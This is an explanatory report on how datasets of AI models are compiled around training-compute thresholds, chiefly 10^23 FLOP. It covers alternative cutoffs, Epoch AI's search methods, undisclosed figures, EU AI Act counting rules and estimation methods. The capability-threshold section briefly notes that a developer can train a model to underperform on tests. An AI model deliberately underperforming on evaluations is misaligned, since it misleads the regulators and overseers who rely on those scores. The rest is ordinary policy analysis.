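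Erben and colleagues point out that a threshold based on training cost measures much the same thing as a compute threshold, with extra complications. The price of computation falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year, and there is no agreement on whether to include salaries and failed experiments. They cite a cost of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, while the H100 rental prices used earlier give about $20 million, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether such a model is above or below a $10 million threshold. Of the 3,731 models in Epoch AI's dataset, only 225 have a cost estimate, while 1,429 have a compute figure.

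A fixed cost threshold would also become outdated, though more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that spending on the largest training runs grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, or tenfold in a little over two and a half years. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends that regulators set separate thresholds for cost and compute and require itemised accounts of both. That could work for a regulator with the power to see the accounts.

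**Capability.** Test results are closer to what most people want to know about a model, and outsiders with access to it can often reproduce them. The California report rates them above compute for outside verification; confirming a compute figure may require access to the developer's hardware records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses test results to set a moving threshold. It defines a frontier system as a general-purpose one whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. It acknowledges problems with time-based thresholds and suggests that these help explain why regulators more often use compute, revenue or spending.

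Capability scores are harder to use across a whole database. Tests for chatbots don't work for AlphaGo Zero or a protein model, and Epoch AI found no standard benchmarks for leading image and video models. Scores also vary with the wording of the questions, and a developer can train a model to underperform. Erben and colleagues suggest combining many benchmarks into a single score, which would reduce the influence of any one test but still leave out models that only their developers can use.

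Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. They argue that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than the models do, but concede that nobody has found a better property of models than compute as a trigger. Company size is a poor way to select models because it would include every minor model from a large company and exclude an important one from a small company. The California report makes a similar objection, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Outsiders also rarely know how much of a company's research budget goes to AI.

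A dataset could set its cutoff by number of users, which is some indication of a model's effects but is available only after release. Developers of downloadable models may not know the number even then, because people can run copies without telling them.

**Parameter count** is the easiest of these for an outsider to apply. Epoch AI lists it for 2,377 models, far more than it has compute figures for. But parameter count doesn't reflect how much data a model was trained on, and it makes mixture-of-experts models look as if they took more compute to train than they did. It is more useful for deciding which models to investigate than for classifying them.

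Compute is a fairly good basis for a cutoff compared with the alternatives. Epoch AI has compute figures for only 38 percent of the models in its dataset, but such figures are available for many more models than cost figures are. Compute also applies to a Go program as readily as to a chatbot.

### Storing the estimate and deriving the labels

A dataset can support several cutoffs if it stores each model's estimated compute and release date. A short formula can then label models by a fixed threshold, a relative one or both, and readers can apply their own thresholds. Epoch AI's records already contain most of the information needed: the compute figure, how staff obtained it, a confidence grade and notes on the evidence.

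Its entry for Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023, shows how the labels can differ. Staff estimated the model's training compute at 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from chip-hours and 8.4 × 10^23 from parameters and tokens, and recorded 8.1 × 10^23. The largest known model at the time was GPT-4, which used roughly 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP by Rahman and colleagues' figures.

| Rule | Does Llama 2-70B meet it? |
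|---|---|
| More than 10^23 FLOP | Yes, eight times over |
| More than 10^25 FLOP | No, it used about a twelfth of that |
| At least a tenth of the largest model's compute | No, GPT-4 used over 20 times as much |
| At least a thirtieth of the largest model's compute | Yes |
| Training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars | Yes, at an estimated $1.10 million |

The first two answers would hold under any plausible error in the estimate. The cost answer would change if the estimate were 10 percent too high, and the answer for a thirtieth would change if GPT-4 had used about a third more compute than Epoch AI estimates. A database that stored only "yes" or "no" would hide these differences. Epoch AI's field for 10^23, for example, is "yes" both for models that exceed the threshold and for models that only might. Readers have to check the compute figure to tell them apart.

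Compilers should also store the date of each estimate and the wording of each label's rule, and keep old editions of the data. Then, when a rule changes, for example from the top 10 models to the top 5, anyone can apply either version to the whole database and reproduce an earlier chart. Where developers give enough detail, compilers could list the compute for pretraining, fine-tuning and other work separately, so that readers can apply different legal definitions of total training compute.

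If staff search only for models above 10^23 FLOP, readers can raise the threshold later but can't lower it, because nobody collected the smaller models. If the Commission had kept its draft figure of 10^22, a dataset that started at 10^23 would have missed every model in between. Anyone who wants a dataset to follow the legal threshold should therefore start collecting well below its current value, perhaps at a tenth of it, though this means researching many more small models.

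## Finding the models, including those whose compute is undisclosed

No public register lists every AI model, so anyone compiling a dataset has to search for models before estimating their compute. Epoch AI searches many kinds of source to reduce the chance of missing a model. It also keeps a separate list of unconfirmed models, whose developers have published too little to show whether the models exceed 10^23 FLOP.

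### The 2024 search, source by source

Rahman and colleagues started with benchmarks, because researchers routinely report scores on them and the models trained with the most compute tend to do best. Their main source was Papers With Code, a website that collected machine-learning papers and their code and ranked models by test results. They examined the top-ranked model on every benchmark with more than 100 evaluated models. This method finds leading models quickly, but it can miss a second-place model that used just as much compute, or models in a new field where no benchmark has that many entries.

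They looked further down a few other rankings. They went through Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two chatbots' answers, and took every model likely to have used 10^23 FLOP. They also checked a Stanford leaderboard and two that rank models on Chinese-language tests, SuperCLUE and OpenCompass. None of these rankings covers models that nobody has tested publicly.

They then went through every model on Papers With Code with at least a billion parameters, which added large models that led no benchmark. This step could find a model only if its developer had published a paper and a parameter count. The minimum size excluded very little in 2024, since a model with fewer than a billion parameters needs an enormous amount of text to reach the threshold. It may exclude more now, because leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the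 field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. Training a model with 900 million parameters on 20 trillion tokens would use 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, but the search would leave that model out.

Epoch AI next searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face for models with at least a billion parameters and more than 100 downloads. This search finds models that have no paper, but it misses closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service. It also returns many duplicates. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) puts the site's total at more than two million models, many of them re-uploads, format conversions or quantized copies (versions that store each parameter less precisely to save memory). Making such a copy involves no new training. The paper's study of carbon emissions covers only the 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads. Epoch AI's lower cutoff means far more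 checking, but a higher one would exclude little-used models from small developers, which a compiler is least likely to find elsewhere.

To find models that the English-language press had missed, the team searched in 15 other languages: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Hebrew, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Persian, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Urdu. They chose three to six AI keywords per language, entered them in the most popular search engine for that language, and read the first 100 results from 2020 onwards for each keyword, or between 4,500 and 9,000 results in all. The Chinese searches were among the most productive. On Baidu, the Chinese equivalents of "chatbot", "trillion parameter" and "large AI model" turned up many large-scale models new to Epoch AI. The method relies on press coverage and on keywords that local journalists use, and it leaves out languages such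 as Indonesian, Vietnamese and Italian.

Staff also read blog posts and press releases from Anthropic, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, though not exhaustively. Company announcements are often the only source on closed models, but they often give no training details. The team searched the academic literature too, and found no large-scale models that the other methods had missed. Papers were still useful for information about known models, since 53 of the 81 confirmed models had one.

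### What has changed since

Two of these steps relied on Papers With Code, which shut down in July 2025. Its old data, including 1,500 leaderboards, is still public, according to Coursera's *Papers With Code*. Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026), from a site intended to replace the service, reports that the web address now leads to a Hugging Face page of trending papers. Niels, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, is rebuilding the service with AI agents that read papers and compile leaderboards, and for now he checks the results himself. The archive is still useful for older models, but finding new ones requires other rankings.

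Epoch AI has also automated more of its search. The 2024 system covered five languages a month, so it took three months to get through all 15. Epoch AI now runs an automated search every week through Google's search interface, and staff add other models by hand. It expects to list major models within two weeks of release, but less prominent ones can take months, so the last few months of any count are likely to be incomplete. Because of this delay, Kumar and Manning fitted their April 2025 forecast to models from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024.

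Coverage also varies by field and period. In June 2026, Epoch AI gave these figures for the 3,545 models then in its database:

| Period and field | Models | Epoch AI's view of its coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Language, since 2018 | 1,801 | Most thorough, with a delay for the newest |
| Vision, since 2018 | 536 | Most thorough, with a delay for the newest |
| Language, 2010–2018 | 131 | Fair |
| Vision, 2010–2018 | 152 | Fair |
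| All fields, before 2010 | 215 | Sparse |

The thin coverage of models from before 2010 makes no difference at 10^23 FLOP, because no known model reached that scale until 2017. Weaker coverage of specialised fields, such as audio generation, matters more.

Another gap arises because Epoch AI prefers to list the version of a model family that used the most compute, and adds others if they are notable in their own right. Applied strictly, this rule would leave out some models above the threshold. For example, Meta trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on the same two trillion tokens as the 70-billion version, so the smaller model used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. A full count of models above the threshold would include both.

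### How a model gets onto the unconfirmed list

Some of the best-known models of early 2024, such as Anthropic's Claude 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora, had no published compute figure and too little published detail for a direct estimate. Leaving them out would have made the collection look odd, so Rahman and colleagues put models like these in a second table. They selected them in four steps:

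1. Take the models in the database published in 2022 or later whose training compute is unknown.
2. Remove any with fewer than 3 billion parameters or fewer than 10 billion training data points (tokens, for a language model).
3. Remove models that developers made by fine-tuning another model.
4. Inspect the rest by hand, and remove those whose hardware or abilities suggest less than 10^23 FLOP.

The size limits in the second step are loose. A language model exactly at both limits would use 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of the threshold. The limits remove models that are obviously too small, but they can't remove a model whose developer discloses neither number, so the decision depends mostly on the manual review. The parameter limit can exclude a model that belongs on the list. For example, a model with 2 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would use 1.2 × 10^23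 FLOP. Such a model would have been unusual in 2024 but is less so now.

Excluding fine-tuned models keeps a single pretraining run from appearing dozens of times under different names. Epoch AI also excluded them in its 2025 search for models above 10^25 FLOP, counting Meta's Llama 3.1 405B once despite its many variants.

The first release had more unconfirmed models than confirmed ones, but the balance has since shifted:

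| Date | Confirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 81 | 86 | 51% |
| October 2024 | 127 | 94 | 43% |
| July 2025 (reported by The Stack) | 201 | 126 | 39% |

The share could have fallen without developers becoming more open, because a model can move to the confirmed column when Epoch AI finds a way to estimate its compute, for example from its benchmark scores. Growth in downloadable models, whose compute is usually easy to estimate, probably also contributed to the fall.

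In April 2024, Epoch AI wrote that the unconfirmed models "could exceed" the threshold, and by October it wrote that they likely did. The October page also refers to "221 large-scale models with known compute", but that total must include the 94 unconfirmed models as well as the 127 confirmed ones. Anyone quoting a total should check whether it includes both groups.

### Why the missing figures are not random

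Of the 81 confirmed models, 74 were language models or combined language with images. Image generators, video generators and robotics systems made up a larger share of the unconfirmed list. Rahman and colleagues cite commercial secrecy as a reason for products such as Runway's video generator Gen-2. Robotics developers usually have to collect their own data and often keep it private, whereas many language models use public datasets that others have already measured.

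The lack of standard benchmarks also makes image and video models harder to find. For its 10^25 search, Epoch AI had to go through the leading services one by one and compare them by user preference and by how much hardware the developer had. Its reference point for image generators was Stable Diffusion 3, whose reported training compute was below 10^23 FLOP. Fame is therefore poor evidence for listing an image generator, since even a well-known one may not be a large-scale model.

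Among language models, whether a compute estimate exists depends mainly on whether the model is open or closed. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) covers 62 systems. All 35 with downloadable weights had a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed systems had none, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Costa chose the systems partly for an analysis that needed compute data, which may have inflated the coverage of open models, but the difference is far too large for that to explain it. Costa also warns against treating the missing figures as random. The choice of models affects company rankings too. Anthropic and Alibaba moved up when Rahman and colleagues included unconfirmed models.

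Missing compute figures are less of a problem at 10^23 FLOP than at higher thresholds. A run of that size costs about $200,000 in chip rental, so researchers can conclude that Anthropic's latest flagship model used more than 10^23 FLOP without seeing the company's records. Smaller commercial models are harder to classify, such as an image generator from a start-up or a chatbot that a software company built for its business customers.

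### Products without a known model, and models without a product

Some commercial products run on another company's model, and it isn't always clear which ones do. YouChat and the writing service Rytr ran on OpenAI's GPT models, so listing them would have counted OpenAI's work twice. Rahman and colleagues couldn't tell whether Salesforce's EinsteinGPT and some of Microsoft's Azure chatbots used OpenAI models or the companies' own. They were almost certain that Tako, a chatbot in TikTok, did not run on GPT-4, but had no idea how much compute its developer, ByteDance, had used. Security companies such as Darktrace disclose even less.

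A laboratory may also train a large model and tell nobody. Rahman and colleagues don't know how many such models exist. They suggest identifying the organisations capable of training one, which would limit the number of possible developers. That limit is less useful now than it was in 2024 because many more organisations can afford 10^23 FLOP.

### Developers now disclose less

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies on how much they reveal about their main models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies and found that only IBM and the US company Writer disclosed the compute of their final training run. Disclosure was worst for the models that probably used the most compute. The Israeli company AI21 Labs had reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP for its model in 2024, six times the threshold, but gave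 no figure in 2025.

The average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of that fall comes from stricter scoring, since Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the team raised the standard for several items. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report is a cleaner comparison, and it fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025.

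*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) checked 754 notable models from Epoch AI's data for anything that would help outsiders estimate their environmental impact: published energy or emissions figures, compute data or downloadable weights. Openness improved from 2019 to 2022 and then declined, and by early 2025 developers had released none of these for most new models. This is only a rough guide to compute disclosure, because weights alone don't reveal how much text a model trained on.

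Developers of open models rarely state their compute either, but they usually publish enough for someone else to calculate it. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, reviewed the documentation of 41 open releases. Only two met the standard for disclosing final training compute, while 37 disclosed the size of their training data. Anyone can count the parameters of a downloadable model, so compute can be estimated for most of these releases as 6 × parameters × tokens. The standard was also strict, and some developers who failed it had given chip-hours without enough explanation. Even so, disclosure declined between successive releases within model families, with later versions losing credit for compute information ten times and gaining it six times. OLMo 3, from a family known for its openness, lost the credit for training compute that OLMo 2 had earned.

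For leading closed models, the inputs are missing as well. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their most resource-intensive models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Google was slow to publish its technical report on Gemini 2.5 and that Meta published none for Llama 4.

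### EU documentation stays mostly private

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the computational resources they used for training. These documents could supply much of the missing compute data if they were public, but the Act requires providers to give them to the authorities only on request. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, includes a *Model Documentation Form* that marks which items are for the AI Office and which are for companies building on the model. Providers again release the AI Office's items only when it asks. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* requires signatories to publish contact details through which the office and those companies can request information. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing more but doesn't require it, as the Open Data Institute's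 *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency?* points out.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) explains that the summary of training content is one of the few documents providers must publish. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that even a rough dataset size allows a general estimate of compute, so the summary could help indirectly. Near the threshold, though, a rough size may not be enough. If a provider said only that a 7-billion-parameter model had trained on between 1 and 10 trillion tokens, its compute could be from 4.2 × 10^22 to 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP. For a closed model, the parameter count is usually secret too, so the summary alone wouldn't allow even that estimate.

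## Deciding which computation counts towards the total

Even a developer with complete records must decide which computation to count before it can tell whether a model took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. Other models may now generate some of the training text, score the model's answers or provide examples for it to imitate, and developers discard part of this output. Counting this extra computation can make a language model's total several times larger, and it makes one famous Go program's total several hundred times larger.

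### Three counting rules

Epoch AI's main compute figure for a model counts pretraining, plus the compute used to train any pretrained model that the developer reused as a component. If a company builds an image-reading chatbot on an existing language model, the chatbot's figure includes the language model's training. Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. It classes a stage as fine-tuning if the developers call it that, or if it is clearly a separate stage that starts from a pretrained model. But Epoch AI also describes its main figure as the "total training compute", so fine-tuning may be in both columns, and adding them together may count it twice.

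For ordinary general-purpose models, the European Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which includes pretraining and fine-tuning. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, it uses cumulative training compute, which covers all work that contributed to the model's capabilities. This wider count comes from recital 111 of the AI Act, which gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The Commission thought a complete list impossible because the methods vary so much and change so fast.

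The update-only rule applies at the 10^23 FLOP threshold, and the cumulative rule applies at the 10^25 threshold. Someone compiling a dataset who uses the cumulative rule at 10^23 will therefore list models that fail the EU's compute test.

Post-training, which is everything after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, can also be counted separately. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to enforce international AI agreements, lists a proposal to ban training above 10^24 FLOP in total and, separately, post-training above 10^23 FLOP. A model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP of pretraining and 2 × 10^22 FLOP of post-training exceeds 10^23 FLOP by Epoch AI's rule and both EU rules, but is well within the proposed limit on post-training.

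None of these rules counts inference, which means running a finished model for its users. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares existing compute thresholds, finds that they all depend on training compute and that none imposes a duty based on inference. Running a model can still count towards the training total when a developer does it to produce training data.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training data that a model generates. Suppose a developer trains a 3-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this takes 6 × 3 billion × 5 trillion = 9 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the threshold.

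Suppose that 1 trillion of those tokens came from a 14-billion-parameter model. The developer used it to generate 10 trillion tokens, kept the best tenth and published none of them. Generating text needs only the forward pass, so it took 2 × 14 billion × 10 trillion = 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, three times as much as training the small model.

| Counting rule | Work included | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Pretraining | 9 × 10^22 |
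| EU, update-only | Training on the 5 trillion tokens | 9 × 10^22 |
| EU, cumulative | Training, plus generating all 10 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| EU, cumulative, if the generated data is public | Training on the 5 trillion tokens | 9 × 10^22 |

The discarded nine tenths of the samples account for most of the computation used for generation. The European Commission includes this computation in the cumulative total because the developer had to generate all the samples to find the best ones. Leaving it out would reduce the total to about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, still above the threshold.

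The Commission exempts the computation used to generate public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to distinguish that data from other public data. This is sensible for developers who train on internet text, a growing share of which comes from chatbots. But it also means that a developer could reduce its cumulative total by publishing a synthetic dataset, without changing the model. A company that buys private synthetic data has to include the computation used to generate it, although the seller has the records.

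Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Joint Research Centre, would exclude reusable synthetic data even from the cumulative total. They compare it to an ordinary dataset, which a developer can store and use to train other models. They also doubt that anyone can consistently measure the compute used to generate it, since one developer may generate ten answers for each one it keeps and another may generate a hundred. Some of the compute records are also unavailable. UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers for training chatbots, drew on 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute.

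The study acknowledges that recital 111 supports the opposite view, so the Commission had little choice. Dataset compilers have more freedom, and for them the measurement problem seems decisive, because outsiders hardly ever learn how much text a developer generated and discarded. A compiler who applied the cumulative rule would have good figures for a few unusually open developers and guesses for the rest.

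### Failed experiments

The cumulative total includes computation spent on discarded samples but not on failed experiments. The European Commission excludes work that improves a model only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory research or a synthetic data experiment whose results the developer discards. It also excludes tests of the finished model. Erben and colleagues also exclude abandoned training runs, which they liken to general progress in the field.

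The difference between a discarded sample and a failed experiment can be small. If a developer generates 10 trillion tokens, finds them useless and starts again, the computation used to generate them doesn't count towards the total, but all of it counts if the developer keeps 1 percent of the tokens.

Counting the computation used in experiments would raise many totals, though nobody outside a company could tell by how much. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters built a model by further training an open one from Alibaba. The chips for the final run of the larger version cost under $450,000. The whole project cost about $40 million, including staff, experts and suppliers, and most of that went on reusable research, engineering and experiments.

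Recomputation is a less obvious exclusion. To save memory, a computer may discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from 6 operations per parameter per token to 8. This would raise the 3-billion-parameter model's total from 9 × 10^22 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP without improving the model, which is a good reason to leave recomputation out.

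### Self-play and counting by default

AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. It searched through possible continuations before each move, and later trained its neural network to predict the moves the search had chosen. According to Erben and colleagues, the search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, 540 times the 10^11 FLOP used to train on the result.

AlphaGo Zero exceeds the threshold in Epoch AI's data only because Epoch AI counts self-play. If the network trained on each move about once, learning made up less than 0.2 percent of the total computation. At that share, learning alone would have exceeded 10^23 FLOP only if the whole project had used about 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than GPT-4 used six years later.

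Erben and colleagues would also count self-play. They include compute by default and exempt it only on clear grounds, because nobody can predict the next training method and a fixed list would soon be out of date. In doubtful cases, they count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Self-play meets the second condition because the current network generates the positions, which would be much less useful for training a different network. Other Go programs could presumably still learn something from those games, so self-play differs from reusable synthetic data only in degree.

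The EU's update-only rule is less clear about self-play. Erben and colleagues count self-play under almost the same wording as the Commission's, compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", but the Commission gives no such example for ordinary models. The question doesn't matter for a Go program, which isn't a general-purpose model, but it does for language models, because their reinforcement learning works in a similar way. By the formula in the first section, writing and checking an answer takes 4 of the 10 operations per parameter for each token.

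A model might use 8 × 10^22 FLOP for pretraining and 3 × 10^22 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP if all of this computation counts, but 9.8 × 10^22, just below the threshold, if only the learning steps count.

Such cases used to be rare because post-training took so little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one method of training on people's preferences added about 5 × 10^20 FLOP to Tülu 405B, an open model whose original training took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. But they also cite an estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20 percent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training.

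Under the study's proposal, developers could save paperwork by skipping detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20 percent of the total. This would make little difference at 10^25 FLOP, where the study focuses on tenfold differences. Near a cutoff, though, it can change whether a model exceeds it. If a recorded 9 × 10^22 FLOP is only 80 percent of the work, the true total is about 1.1 × 10^23.

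### Teachers, reward models and merged weights

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The European Commission excludes the computation used to train the teacher, even from the student's cumulative total. But if the developer uses the teacher to generate private training text for the student, the computation for that counts as synthetic data generation.

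The teacher may instead supply its probabilities for every possible next token, which tell the student more than the single correct answer would. Erben and colleagues count this work as well. If a 70-billion-parameter teacher did it for all 5 trillion tokens in the earlier example, it would use 7 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly eight times as much as the student's own training. The student would be far above the threshold on a cumulative count and still below it on the update-only count. (What this does to compute as a sign of ability is a separate problem.)

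The Commission also excludes the compute used to train reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. It doesn't list the compute used to run them among its exclusions, and its general rule for cumulative compute suggests that this should count, since the scores shape what the model learns. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to run a reward model that stays fixed. They would also count the compute used to train both models when two models train each other.

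Developers can also merge existing models into a new one by averaging their parameters. The Commission adds the compute used to train the merged models to the cumulative total, but doesn't explain what to do when those models were built from the same earlier model. Erben and colleagues would count the shared compute once. For example, a developer might pretrain a model with 6 × 10^22 FLOP, train two copies on different subjects with 3 × 10^22 FLOP each, and merge them. Counting the shared pretraining once gives 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while adding the two copies' full totals gives 1.8 × 10^23.

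The study is less consistent about developers who build a mixture of experts from several trained models. It recommends counting only the largest model's compute, so ten models of 10^25 FLOP would still count as 10^25 FLOP, on the grounds that combining models mostly reuses abilities they already have. That is also true of merging, where the study adds the compute of the separate parts. The study acknowledges that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but says this is not known to be common.

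### Number precision

Chips can do arithmetic with numbers of different lengths, such as 32, 16 or 8 bits. Halving the length typically doubles the speed. Epoch AI and the European Commission count every operation equally, regardless of number length. Erben and colleagues support this, arguing that models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at 16 and 32 bits.

They make an awkward exception for models that store each parameter in a single bit, suggesting that the factor of 6 in the usual formula could fall to 0.16. They get this figure by comparing the energy the operations use, so the result is no longer a count of operations. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 40 trillion tokens would have 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula and 1.9 × 10^22 by this one. For a dataset that covers many kinds of model, counting operations and recording the precision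 separately is simpler and more consistent.

### What counts as one model

A total also depends on what counts as one model. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Each checkpoint's total includes the computation used to train the earlier ones, so adding the totals would count the same training several times. In Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the preference for the version with the most compute applies both to checkpoints and to different sizes within a family. But developers often pretrain each size separately, which gives it its own total.

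The European Commission treats the large pretraining run as the start of a model's lifecycle. It considers anything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, to be further development of the same model. Monthly updates to a chatbot therefore don't create new models, but their compute counts towards the model's total. If a provider releases a model at 8 × 10^22 FLOP and later trains it with another 3 × 10^22 FLOP, the model passes the threshold after its release.

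This broad definition also affects small models derived from large ones. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, concludes that a smaller variant is still a general-purpose model if the larger model it came from met the test. On that reading, a provider can't escape its duties by distilling its own large model into one whose training took 9 × 10^22 FLOP. Someone compiling a dataset who counted only the small model's own training would put it below the threshold.

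*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that the guidelines never clearly define an "AI model", which leaves the status of some modified models uncertain. Datasets have the same problem, and the practical solution is to decide what counts as one model and apply that definition throughout. Listing each separately pretrained model once, with later versions grouped under it, is close to the EU's approach and keeps the dataset from filling up with versions of popular models.

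### When someone else modifies the model

If a company further trains someone else's general-purpose model, the European Commission treats that company as the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant. Its indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The Commission made the threshold relative because the same amount of new data takes more compute to learn in a large model than in a small one. If the modifier updates all the parameters of a dense model, the parameter count cancels out:

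(6 × parameters × new tokens) ÷ (6 × parameters × original tokens) = new tokens ÷ original tokens

The modifier therefore passes the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the threshold is about 1.7 trillion tokens, or 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

The draft set a fixed threshold of roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*. That much computation costs only about $6,000 at the chip rental prices used earlier. The final rule is far more lenient towards anyone who modifies a large model. The European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional cases, according to its *General FAQ*.

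Modifiers who cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute use a fallback value. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP (3.3 × 10^24) if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (3.3 × 10^22) otherwise. The lower value can be much stricter than the normal rule. Llama 2-70B took about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so a modifier who knows this can use up to 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, about eight times the lower fallback value.

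A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only the modification. Its copyright policy and summary of training content cover only the data used for that modification. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the original provider may still have its own duties. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified version is one too, and the modifier takes on the extra duties for such models. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, it can be hard to tell who made the modification, and the answer may depend on who controls the model's weights.

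The fallback could change the result for Thomson. Chen and colleagues had at most 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and the final run of the larger version took three weeks. At 40 percent of each chip's top speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, that is at most 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The original model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, uses 17 billion parameters per token. The modification would exceed a third of the original's compute only if Alibaba had trained it on fewer than about 18 trillion tokens, which is unlikely for a leading model of 2026. Under the normal rule, Thomson Reuters therefore probably isn't the provider of a new general-purpose model. If it couldn't estimate Alibaba's compute, the limit would be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and a run of that size would be about 18 times the limit. Epoch AI's rule avoids this question because it includes the compute of a reused base model, which alone puts Thomson above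 10^23 FLOP.

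## Estimating the total and classifying models near the line

After deciding which operations to count, a dataset compiler needs a total for each model. A few developers publish one. For other models, an outsider can calculate how much arithmetic the chips did or how much the model's design required, or infer the compute from test scores. The error can range from a few percent to a factor of 30. Even the largest error wouldn't put a model at 10^25 FLOP below the 10^23 threshold, but a much smaller one could put a model at 2 × 10^23 below it.

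### Estimating from chip time

The European Commission gives the hardware method as a product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. Epoch AI gives the example of ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI reported that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 30 percent utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

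Epoch AI had to assume two of the inputs, the number format and the utilisation. OpenAI didn't state the number format, which determines the peak speed, so Epoch AI assumed that a large company in 2020 would have used 16-bit numbers. Erben and colleagues put utilisation for language models at 20 to 60 percent, a wider range than Epoch AI's 30 to 50, so the same chip-hours could mean totals that differ by up to a factor of three. Developers rarely report the real utilisation, and Epoch AI has it for 63 of its 3,731 models. For 25 models it has another measure, which counts everything the chips did, including repeated calculations. The EU's rule excludes repeated calculations, so using that measure would overstate the total.

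The hardware method works for any training technique. The search that AlphaGo Zero ran before each move took up chip time like any other work, so nobody has to model it. But chip time doesn't show which work counts under a given rule. The method also misses computation on other companies' chips, for example when a developer pays to generate training text with a closed model.

### Counting operations from the design

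The second method multiplies the operations in one full pass through the model by the number of passes. For dense language models this reduces to 6 × parameters × tokens. For other designs, someone has to add up the operations layer by layer.

Epoch AI counted the operations used to train the first transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. A forward pass took about 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token, and adding the backward pass tripled that. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, which gives a total of 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The short formula, with the reported 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10^18, over a third more. Most of the difference comes from the tables that convert words into numbers, which hold about 30 percent of the parameters in Epoch AI's count but need almost no arithmetic to look up a value. If a small modern model had the same share of parameters in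 these tables and the formula gave 1.3 × 10^23, its real total would be about 9 × 10^22. The problem mostly disappears if the model uses the same table to produce its output, because that step does multiply by every number in the table.

The formula also omits part of the computation used for attention. The Commission limits the formula to models with far more parameters than a twelfth of the passage length, a condition that practically every language model meets. For passages of 32,768 tokens, a twelfth is about 2,700, and even a small model has hundreds of millions of parameters. OpenAI's scaling-law paper instead compares the passage length with the model's width, so the Commission has probably confused width with parameter count. For large models the omission is usually minor. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25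 FLOP with a detailed count, a difference of about 6 percent.

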